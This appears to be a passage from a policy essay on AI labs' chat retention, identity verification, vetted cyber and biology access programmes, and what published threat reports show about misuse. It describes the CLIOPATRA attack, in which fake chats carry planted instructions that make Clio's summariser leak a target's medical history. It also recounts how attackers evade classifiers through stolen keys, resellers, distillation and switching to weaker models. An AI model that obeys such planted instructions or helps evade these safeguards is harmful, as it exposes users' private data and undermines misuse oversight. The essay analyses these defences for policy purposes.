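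This method is good at finding many accounts doing the same thing. A single request for an article written to rank well in search engines is unremarkable, but a large cluster of formulaic ones may be a spam operation. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude.ai, and banned the network. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for unexpected behaviour after launches, and to find topics where its classifiers flag too much or too little.

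Clio is poorly suited to finding a lone attacker. If one person spends a month planning a poisoning, the minimum group size that protects other users' privacy will hide that person too, or Clio will place the conversations in a larger group about chemistry. The published study also left out business customers, so it doesn't cover misuse through the API. Because a group description doesn't identify anyone, Anthropic must have traced the spam network back to particular accounts to ban it, which it could do only because it had kept the records. Clio reduces how much analysts need to read, but the provider still has to store the chats.

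Clio's privacy protection isn't absolute either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding fake chats that resembled a target's. The fake chats brought the target's group up to the minimum size and contained instructions that caused the summarising model to reveal the target's details. An attacker who knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial target chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack was. An outside audit during Anthropic's August 2026 pilot with external researchers did not identify any users.

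*Urania* (2025) proposes a system that formally guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published results. This guarantee would protect users better than Clio's instructions to leave out private details, but it would make the results even less useful for finding one dangerous person, because it is meant to keep individuals from standing out.

### Two views of consumer privacy

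One view is that a lab can give millions of people access with little identification because it can see what they write. A conversation about spreading ransomware is much better evidence of what someone is trying to do than a passport check is. Open access also helps people who have good reasons not to give their name, such as someone asking about an illness or a violent partner. When OpenAI removed the login requirement in 2024, it said it wanted to make AI accessible to anyone curious about it.

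This view overlooks that a provider who sees a bad conversation can stop it but may not be able to stop the person, who can open another account. It also underestimates how much the content reveals. Someone who signs up with a throwaway email address may then paste in their CV, a medical letter and a message to their landlord, from which the provider can learn who they are without checking their identity.

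The opposing view is that individuals deserve the kind of confidentiality that businesses can negotiate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for something similar on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025. He said people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a therapist, lawyer or doctor, but without the legal privilege that protects those conversations. OpenAI had its own interest in the argument, because it was then under the court order to preserve chats.

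A legal privilege for AI chats would mostly restrict courts and opposing lawyers. It would not in itself stop OpenAI from scanning chats or having staff investigate flagged ones, so it is compatible with misuse detection but would not help users who object to the company reading their chats. American lawyer-client privilege has an exception for conversations that further a crime, and a privilege for AI chats could have one too.

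Some chatbot services are designed to keep users' chats private from the operator. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in July 2025. It promises to keep no logs and encrypts saved chats so that only the user can read them. Confer, from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, runs its model on confidential-computing hardware, which is meant to shut out even the operator. A service like this could still run a classifier inside the protected hardware and refuse dangerous requests, but its staff could not search old chats. In effect, its users get zero data retention (ZDR) without the approval process that a business customer such as a bank goes through. These limits on detecting misuse matter more as the models behind such services become more capable.

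### Risk or bargaining power

There is a reasonable safety argument for giving individuals less privacy than companies. A lab approves an organisation before granting zero data retention (ZDR), and a large organisation can monitor its own staff. Often only the provider can notice what an individual does with a chatbot at home. If anyone with an email address could switch off storage, people planning serious misuse would be among the first to do so.

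This argument doesn't explain all of the differences, though. OpenAI may train on personal chats unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business content. This is probably because companies would otherwise refuse to buy the product, not because their text is less likely to involve malware.

Anthropic's identity checks are also hard to explain by risk alone. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that a policy taking effect on 8 July 2026 lets the company ask Free, Pro and Max users for government identification and biometric data, but does not apply to business subscriptions. Users who comply are no longer anonymous, yet Anthropic's retention page offers them no shorter storage period. If anonymity were the main reason for keeping their text, identifying them ought to affect how long it is kept. Anthropic could correctly reply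 that a passport reveals little about a person's intentions, but registration papers also reveal little about a company's.

Bargaining power also explains why Anthropic's retreat from the June retention rule helped only large customers. A solo lawyer on a Pro plan owes clients the same confidentiality as a 500-lawyer firm does, but only the firm is likely to have an account manager it can call.

A lab could offer individuals better privacy terms without requiring them to have their own cloud storage. Adults who have verified their identity and have a clean record could choose to have their chats deleted automatically after 30 days. Human reviewers would read those chats only after a flag, and the lab would notify the user whenever somebody opened one. Anthropic already gives some business customers similar protections. Investigators would lose older text from these users, but the group probably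 contains few serious abusers, and investigators could still keep whatever the classifiers flagged.

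## The case for verifying who the customer is

Labs run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before or during access. An individual who shows Anthropic a passport currently gets no better privacy terms in return, but labs have other reasons to run these checks. Supporters argue that knowing who a customer is can help in ways that reading content cannot. It may deter people from misusing a model, and it helps a lab connect accounts that look unrelated, keep banned people out, and relax its rules for users it has reason to trust.

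### What identity adds to the text

A request to find a software vulnerability looks the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as a reason to base access on identity and trust. A better classifier helps only up to a point, because the attacker can write exactly what the defender would write. A lab that knows the request comes from a hospital's security team has a reason to answer it.

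The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning. The researcher then applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program under their own name, which let Anthropic know who was doing the work. Anthropic approved the application that afternoon, although the work itself had not changed.

Verifying identity also makes it harder to split a project across accounts. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation and may block people who try to verify more. Someone who wants ten verified accounts therefore needs the documents of ten people. To connect the ten accounts through their content, the lab would have to keep the text and notice similarities between accounts.

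A ban on a verified person should also be harder to evade than a ban on an email address, but only if the lab or its verification company keeps enough data to recognise the person next time. This conflicts with deleting ID data quickly, though both aims are reasonable. Persona, which checks documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, deletes documents from ChatGPT's age checks within seven days, so they cannot be used to identify a banned user who returns a month later. For Claude, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives no period and does not mention comparing new documents with those of banned users.

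Deterrence is the hardest of these benefits to measure, since a lab cannot count the people who decided not to try. A passport check probably discourages a curious teenager or a dishonest employee more than a criminal who uses someone else's documents. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI tells applicants for its cyber programme that identification and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards.

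### The ladder of checks

A lab's checks on customers range from asking for an email address to reviewing the customer's work. Each stricter check usually makes it harder for a banned user to return, although abusers do get around some of these checks.

| Check | What the lab learns | What a banned user needs to return |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Where to send messages | A new address, usually free |
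| Phone number | A number and its country | Another SIM card |
| Payment card | A billing record, often with a name | Another card |
| Company verification | A registered organisation, its address and its official number | Another registered company |
| Government ID with a face check | A legal name, a date of birth and a face | Another person's help, or a convincing forgery |
| Vetting of purpose | The applicant's professional record and planned work | Another person or organisation with a suitable record |

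OpenAI introduced ID checks for API customers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that a developer who verified an organisation with a government ID could use advanced models and extra features. OpenAI now runs business and identity verification separately. Some products require both, while advertisers need only business verification, for which OpenAI may check an organisation's official registration or tax records, ask how it plans to use OpenAI's models, and screen it for compliance risks.

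Anthropic began asking some individual Claude users for ID in April 2026. These users need the physical document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, digital driving licences and student cards. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reported at the time that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

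Anthropic says it may ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Users cannot predict from this when they will have to identify themselves. Anthropic has some reason to be vague, because an abuser who knew the exact trigger could avoid it. But that reason applies less to capabilities that always require ID, and Anthropic could list those.

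A registration number shows that a company exists, but anyone can copy one from a public register. Anthropic therefore also asks for the ID of the person applying on the company's behalf, and OpenAI may ask for evidence that the applicant has authority to complete the check.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Customers cannot get the highest tier, vetted access, through payment alone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but Anthropic sells the model only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to its Daybreak programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Payment is still usually necessary. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program excludes the Free plan, and OpenAI requires individual applicants to have an eligible paid plan.

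The table sets out the levels of both programmes in late 2026, from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | What it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, and writing exploits | Organisations, normally up to 75 users |
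| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Adult individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing, with fewer refusals on more models and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | The GPT-6 Cyber model | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |

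Applicants for the higher access levels must provide evidence of their security work. An established testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, and reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

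Both labs also check how well customers protect their accounts, because vetting does little good if someone can steal an approved account. Anthropic's Defense customers must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will stop allowing static or long-lived keys for these customers on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key with a login credential that can't be copied to another device. Users who turn off the required account protection can lose approval and have to verify their identity again. These rules partly answer the objection that a one-time approval does nothing about later theft.

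Vetting has not replaced monitoring in either programme, even though the labs know more about these customers than about almost any others. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except for internal use by organisations with an exemption. It limits the programme on Amazon Bedrock to exempt organisations because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags. OpenAI requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention (ZDR) to set up Private Safety Processing.

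### Vetted access for biology

Biology vetting relies more on institutions. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms describe controls against insiders, such as periodic access reviews and a named person who oversees the programme. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If a breach of the terms harms a third party, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's liability. A university therefore has a financial reason to supervise its researchers, which an individual subscriber's employer would not have.

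Anthropic opened its biology programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, later than its cyber programme. Anthropic says its Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries because of the risk of misuse, so researchers outside the programme had to use the weaker Opus models. R&D World described the programme as invitation-only, for selected US organisations, and developed with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Vetting can determine whether a biologist can use the strongest Claude model at all, while most programmers can do their ordinary work without being vetted.

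### Checks on the customer's own customers

Verifying a software company does not identify the people who use its product. Anthropic's user profiles offer a way to extend identity checks one step further. Anthropic's *User Profiles* and Anthropic's *List User Profiles* describe the parts of the process:

1. The platform registers an end user or a company to which it resells Claude. It can supply a name, a country, the date the account opened and the account's status, along with hashes of the name and email address.
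2. Anthropic returns an identifier, which the platform attaches to each request it makes for that user or company.
3. If the user or company needs vetted access, the platform requests a link to Anthropic's Verification Portal and passes it on. The link expires after a set time.
4. The user or company applies through the portal, and the profile shows whether its "cyber" approval is pending, active or rejected.

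The platform sees the result of the check but does not need to handle the passport. This protects the user if the platform is careless with data and stops the platform from declaring its own customers trustworthy. The details in the first step are much weaker evidence because Anthropic does not verify them and a platform can leave them blank. A dishonest reseller could invent a hundred customers or register a hundred real ones under a single profile.

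The hashes might help Anthropic connect an abuser's accounts on different platforms. If two platforms hashed the same email address in the same way, they would submit the same hash. Anthropic does not describe using the hashes for this, and an abuser could avoid being linked by using a different address on each platform.

Both labs are stricter about passing on vetted access. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers resell their access or build it into a product for outside users, but it has a separate partner programme for that. Anthropic approves some outside uses case by case. A security firm's staff can use Claude for client work if they review the finished work and the client never sees the model's raw output. A defensive product can also qualify if its users cannot direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts, where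 it would know less about the person asking.

### From banks to computing power

The idea of verifying customers comes from banking. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security researcher, compares Anthropic's cyber programme with the duties the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act place on American banks. A bank must tie a real identity to an account before opening it and find out enough about the customer to judge how they are likely to use it. Helton writes that banks became liable for what malicious customers did with the money and could not defend themselves by choosing not to look.

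The comparison with banks is useful, but transactions are easier to interpret than text. A bank has reason to ask questions if a bakery's account suddenly receives millions from abroad, whereas a bakery that asks an AI model about encryption may just be fixing its website.

Egan and Heim applied the banking model to AI. As Ansari summarises their proposal, the US government should require companies that rent out computing power to run KYC checks on customers who use it to develop advanced AI. Heim and other colleagues later proposed that these companies also secure the computing power, keep records and enforce rules. The original proposal was aimed at people training dangerous models, so it does not directly cover people who misuse an existing model through an API.

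Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the API case. It treats access restrictions as one layer of protection against misuse, alongside security, monitoring and safety measures in the model itself. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that tests before release can miss abilities that appear when users add their own software, more computing time or restricted data. Their example is the system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. Their proposals mainly concern the companies that provide AI, but the same reasoning supports asking customers what they plan to combine a model with.

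### Large compute contracts and small API requests

A company that wants thousands of chips for several months signs a large contract in advance, so the seller has time to verify the buyer's identity, and a check costing a few thousand dollars hardly affects the price. An API customer may spend five dollars and send the first request within minutes of signing up. Spending ten minutes checking each of a million API accounts would take a lab about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full-time for a year.

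A lab can check an account once and apply the result to everything the account sends, so the number of requests is less of a problem than it seems. An account shared by an app's users is harder to deal with, because it has far more anonymous people behind it than most compute buyers do. Ansari adds that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring each training run, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

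These differences favour several levels of verification over a single rule. Automated phone and card checks are cheap enough to use on almost everyone, while human vetting makes sense only for the small group of customers who want unusually dangerous capabilities. A platform with many users doesn't fit neatly into either level, because verifying the company doesn't verify its users.

### The law in late 2026

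AI law provides little basis for a general duty to identify API users. Ansari compares the EU AI Act, the since-revoked US executive order on AI, and Britain's emerging rules. All three set thresholds for the computing power used in training, and none imposes obligations on individual uses of a model. The comparison covers only these threshold rules, so it does not rule out duties under other laws, such as sanctions law.

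The labs do not make clear which laws, if any, require them to verify customers. Anthropic says that verification helps it to "comply with legal obligations", but its help page does not name them. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* refers to compliance and to making sure that users are eligible for its services. The published programmes read mostly like the labs' own conditions, though the US government takes part in some of the vetting.

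An export control can still suddenly make it essential for a lab to know who its users are. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* recounts that Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Verifying companies would not have solved this, since an American bank employs foreign nationals too, and Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person using the bank's account.

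The government then let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept restricting Fable 5, even though Fable is the version with more safeguards. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as a sign that officials remained wary of making the technology broadly available. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cybersecurity programme. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards applied to everyone.

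### The costs of identification

Some honest people cannot pass an ID check. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and it does not offer Daybreak in every region. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum about Russian IDs, one user pointed out that the verification company's database had a category for Russian internal passports, although OpenAI does not offer its API in Russia. The clearest answer the user found in OpenAI's help pages was to try it and see.

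People who fail OpenAI's check can keep the access they already have, but they fall further behind each time a new model requires verification. An employer can sometimes help people get access. When an organisation joins Anthropic's Defense Access, the ID check covers the person who applies, and an administrator can add colleagues later. A refugee without a passport might therefore get access through a job, but not as a freelancer.

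ID data is also valuable to thieves. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Users can't change their faces after a theft the way they can change a password. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them into its own systems or train models on them. Someone who broke into Anthropic's chat storage would therefore not find the ID images there, but a breach at Persona could affect customers of both labs.

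A lab could reduce the damage by having Persona delete the images after each check and keep only a code calculated from the document number with a secret key. The code would match if a banned user submitted the same passport again, but would be nearly useless to a thief without the key. It would miss a banned user who returned with a driving licence instead, which would weaken some bans.

Losing anonymity can harm people who have nothing to hide from the lab. A journalist investigating a criminal group may ask about money laundering or malware, and a court could later demand the chats. If Anthropic has the chats and Persona has the journalist's passport, two court orders would be enough to link them. Security researchers who publish under a pseudonym may have to reveal who they are to use their published work as evidence when they apply, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to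 match the name it is verifying.

Supporters of verification can point out that most ordinary use still doesn't require ID, and that a journalist rarely needs a model to write working exploits. This is a good defence of checks tied to a specific dangerous capability, but a poor one of "routine platform integrity checks", because a journalist could plan around a published list of restricted features but not an unexplained request for a passport.

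Small developers have less time and fewer people to deal with failed checks. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that Persona had found a mismatch between a Taiwanese ID in Chinese and an OpenAI account in English. The developer then could not retry with a passport, and support sent what seemed to be automated replies. In *Organization could not be verified*, a paying customer reported that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID had all failed. Two complaints do not show how often this happens, but an honest developer may have no way to correct a mistake, because OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not give further details about a decision.

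OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Anthropic's process is more lenient in some ways. Rejected applicants to its cyber programme can reapply after seven days, and applicants for a higher level get a lower one in the meantime if they qualify. Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record.

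Vetting also gives labs power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives security firms a competitive advantage, and that the labs help decide who gets it. The labs also sell their own security products. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, and Daybreak is both a product suite and an access programme. If a lab rejects a rival's application, the rival could reasonably wonder whether safety was the only reason.

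Criteria that an outsider can check are the best protection against this suspicion. Anthropic's list of accreditations and documents for Red Team Access comes fairly close, although meeting it does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's factors include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much harder for a rejected firm to dispute.

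## What published threat reports show about misuse by tier

The choice between logs, customer-held monitoring and identity checks depends partly on where misuse happens. If most serious abusers used free accounts, stricter rules for banks would achieve little. The main public evidence comes from threat reports, in which labs describe operations they have shut down. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented misuse through free accounts, subscriptions, the API, resellers, stolen keys and even a zero data retention (ZDR) service. But labs can report only the cases they find, and they choose which to publish, so the reports do not show how common misuse is through any of these routes.

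### How much the reports reveal about access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed of these reports. It describes more than 40 operations, ranging from espionage to dating scams. Anthropic picked them as its most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical misuse.

Anthropic names the access route in some of these cases. An Iranian malware developer used free Claude.ai accounts, a hacktivist used stolen API keys, and a dating-app studio bought access through resellers. In many others, it mentions only an "account" or a product such as Claude Code. The product does not identify the tier, because people can use Claude Code through a personal subscription, an enterprise seat or an API key. The word "organization" can also mislead, since the Iranian developer's free accounts were spread over 16 organizations, each with one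 operator.

OpenAI usually identifies the app used and little else about access. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers wrote some messages manually in ChatGPT and automated others through the API, so even with complete data, anyone counting misuse by tier would have to decide where to put them.

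The table shows what five of the labs' publications reveal about access.

| Publication | Product | Plan or account type | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025, main extortion case | Claude Code | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, February 2026, two scam cases | ChatGPT; also the API in one case | One API customer; no ChatGPT plan given | Not given |
| Anthropic, June 2026, study of banned accounts | Claude Code, API and chat, without a count for each | Not given | Not given |
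| OpenAI, June 2026, two influence campaigns | ChatGPT | Not given | VPNs, from China |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Given in some cases | Given in a few cases | Given in some cases, including resellers and stolen keys |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), and the fourth from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI did not give the number of accounts in either of the June campaigns.

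In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The Iranian network used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

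*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. This may partly explain why chat accounts appear so often in threat reports. People use a chatbot for office work as well as for the operation itself, and an investigator can learn far more about them from an internal progress report than from a batch of automated requests to translate comments. A lab could therefore find it easier to build a publishable case from chat than from the API, even if it logged both equally.

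One lab's records may also cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, including scams, influence campaigns and cyber threats. In its October 2025 report of the same title, OpenAI said it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several companies' models.

Google and Microsoft also publish threat intelligence. Anthropic cites a Google tracker of distillation attacks (training a model on another model's answers without permission) and a Microsoft report on malware spread through hotel WiFi. It cites both for the attackers' methods, which do not help compare access tiers. Figures from Google and Microsoft would be especially useful because the companies hold text that the labs cannot see, such as requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

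### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company compared their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (working through a network after breaking in). The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

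Anthropic banned more accounts for cyber activity than it included in this sample, which covers only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. That selection makes sense for a study of techniques, but the sample cannot show the rate of misuse in any tier, and it probably favours tiers with logs. Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers differ from others more in the systems they build to link the stages of an attack than in the number of techniques they use. An investigator generally has to read a lot of an attacker's traffic to recognise such a system.

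The selection also makes the rise to 56% harder to interpret. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic believes and its other evidence suggests. But the share would also have risen if attackers had stayed the same and Anthropic's investigators had become better at documenting the serious ones during the year.

One result comes close to a comparison by tier. An attacker's risk level did not correlate with whether they used Claude Code, the API or a chat interface. This is some evidence against assuming that attackers who use chat are mostly amateurs and that those who use the API are more dangerous. The result does not show how many attackers used each route, so chat could have had ten times as many as the API.

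### Banned-account totals

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its transparency figures. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
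| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this does not show that misuse rose by as much. The two older editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy. The newer ones also mention the consumer and commercial terms and the rules on supported countries, so the later totals may include more kinds of violation. Someone banned only for signing up from an unsupported country could then count the same as someone banned for writing ransomware.

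The number of bans can also exceed the number of people banned, because one person or organization may use many accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba. Anthropic does not explain the increase in bans, but a few large networks could account for much of it.

The higher share of successful appeals suggests Anthropic may be banning more people by mistake. The figure is only a rough guide, because people who run thousands of fake accounts probably appeal less often than honest users. Anthropic does not break down bans or appeals by tier, so these totals cannot show whether it mistakenly bans free users more often than paying customers.

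### Fewer logs, fewer cases

A simple formula shows why published cases are a poor measure of misuse:

published cases = accounts × share misused × share detected × share published

Suppose a lab has 10,000 accounts in a tier with logs and 10,000 in a ZDR tier, and abusers control 100 accounts in each. The lab detects 60 of the abusive accounts in the logged tier but only 6 in the ZDR tier. If it publishes one in six of the cases it detects, readers see ten from the logged tier and one from the ZDR tier. Both tiers have the same number of abusive accounts, but readers might conclude that ZDR customers are ten times safer.

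The effect could be larger or smaller in practice. Live classifiers still run under ZDR, and outsiders can report misuse. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Such tips can reveal misuse in any tier, but the lab then has to confirm it, and under ZDR there may be little text left to check.

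One of Anthropic's biology cases shows that misuse occurs under ZDR, though a single case cannot show how often. A platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic does not serve used a ZDR service to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic began investigating after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The platform's developers had also used Claude outside the ZDR service, through resellers and fake accounts, which gave Anthropic more to investigate. A more careful operator might have left much less evidence. Anthropic, which was already defending its data retention policy, treats the case as support for it.

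Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is better evidence than selected cases because the search started from a defined body of traffic. A similar search of randomly chosen accounts would be even more useful, at least in the tiers with logs.

### Why Fable and Mythos barely appear

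Only one of Anthropic's September cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It was a distillation case, probably the Chinese company Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities.

The selection problem is less serious for Fable than for older models because the June retention rule meant that almost all Fable traffic left a temporary record. If Fable had been available under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), the lack of cases would mean very little. The lack of cases has at least five possible explanations.

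**Stronger safeguards** are the explanation with the best direct evidence. Zhipu gave up on Fable after Fable's safeguards made the attack less effective. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's model because they judged their protections weaker. Anthropic also says its classifiers confined a researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains to two of its weakest models. In both cases, the safeguards moved the misuse to another model without ending it. We can't tell from two cases how many other attackers made the same choice.

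Some abusers may choose cheaper models, especially for jobs that don't need the best model, such as writing fake comments. But price matters little to people spending someone else's money. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys, and the reseller networks also relied on stolen cards.

Fable's newness may partly explain its absence from the September report. Because of its June release and suspension, Fable was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. If Anthropic's 40 or so cases had been spread evenly over those months, about nine would fall in Fable's two. If Fable attracted a tenth of the misuse in that time, the expected number of Fable cases would be 0.9, and there would be roughly a 40% chance of seeing none. If it attracted 30%, the chance would fall to about 7%. Investigations also take time, which makes an early absence even less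 surprising.

**Vetting** can help explain the lack of Mythos cases, but not the lack of Fable cases, since Fable is generally available. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It first opened Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing launch partners and a little over 40 other organisations, a group small enough that it might produce no cases even without vetting. Some attackers did want access, and one group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model but failed.

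Anthropic may have missed some misuse or left it out of its September report. For example, it needed an outside tip to find the contractors who had gained access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also mentions a White House claim that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, had distilled Fable. In its own account of Moonshot, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the requests it traced over one ten-day period went to Opus. Both accounts could be true, but if the White House is right, the September report may understate how much attackers used Fable.

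Safeguards and newness are probably enough to explain the lack of Fable cases, while Mythos also had few users and a vetting process. The September figures don't prove that the 30-day log works. The log may have deterred some attackers, but strong classifiers could have produced the same result over a short period without it.

### Figures that would separate the explanations

Labs could settle much of this by publishing a few figures for each combination of model and tier.

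| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Active accounts and number of requests | Whether a model has few cases because it has few users |
| Requests that classifiers flag or block | Whether attackers try a model and fail, or stay away from it |
| Confirmed cases, including unpublished ones | How far the lab's choice of cases distorts the record |
| Time from first misuse to detection | Whether a new model has been available for long enough to judge |
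| What led to each case, such as a classifier, a log search or a tip | How much the lab's own systems miss |
| Share of staged attacks that the lab detects | How much misuse probably goes unseen |

Data on blocked requests would be especially useful for explaining the lack of cases involving Fable. Anthropic should have records of many failed attempts if Fable's safeguards are the main reason, but few if attackers avoid Fable because of its price or have not yet turned to it. Anthropic would first have to separate real attacks from false positives.

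A lab could use staged attacks to correct its counts for the misuse it misses. Suppose testers run 50 realistic campaigns in each of two tiers, and the lab catches 40 in the tier with logs and 10 under ZDR. If it also confirms eight real cases in each tier, the best estimate is about 10 real operations in the tier with logs (8 ÷ 0.8) and 40 under ZDR (8 ÷ 0.2). These estimates would be rough, since real attackers may behave differently from testers, but far more informative than the equal counts of confirmed cases.

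Labs have a good reason not to publish detection rates by tier, since attackers could use them to choose a tier. An outside auditor could see the exact rates and publish only whether detection is much worse in one tier than another. Anthropic could also divide its 11.4 million bans into free, subscription, API and enterprise accounts, and separate malicious use from violations of the country rules, without helping attackers much.

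## Can misuse be recognised one request at a time?

The central claim in the dispute over retention is that some serious misuse can be recognised only by looking at many requests together. If the claim is false, a lab can classify each request as it arrives, delete the text and lose little. Anthropic based its 30-day rule on the claim, and OpenAI accepts a weaker version of it. But each company was introducing something that depends on the claim, so their agreement doesn't prove it.

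A single request often contains more than one message. Software that calls a model usually resends the whole conversation each time, because the model stores nothing between calls. A classifier that checks one request therefore has access to the conversation so far, but not to the user's other conversations or anyone else's.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A lab has a million accounts, and one in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 100. Its classifier flags 0.1% of benign requests and 2% of malicious ones. If each account sends one request, about 1,000 honest accounts and two malicious ones get a flag. The chance that a flagged account is malicious is then

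2 ÷ (2 + 1,000) ≈ 0.2%

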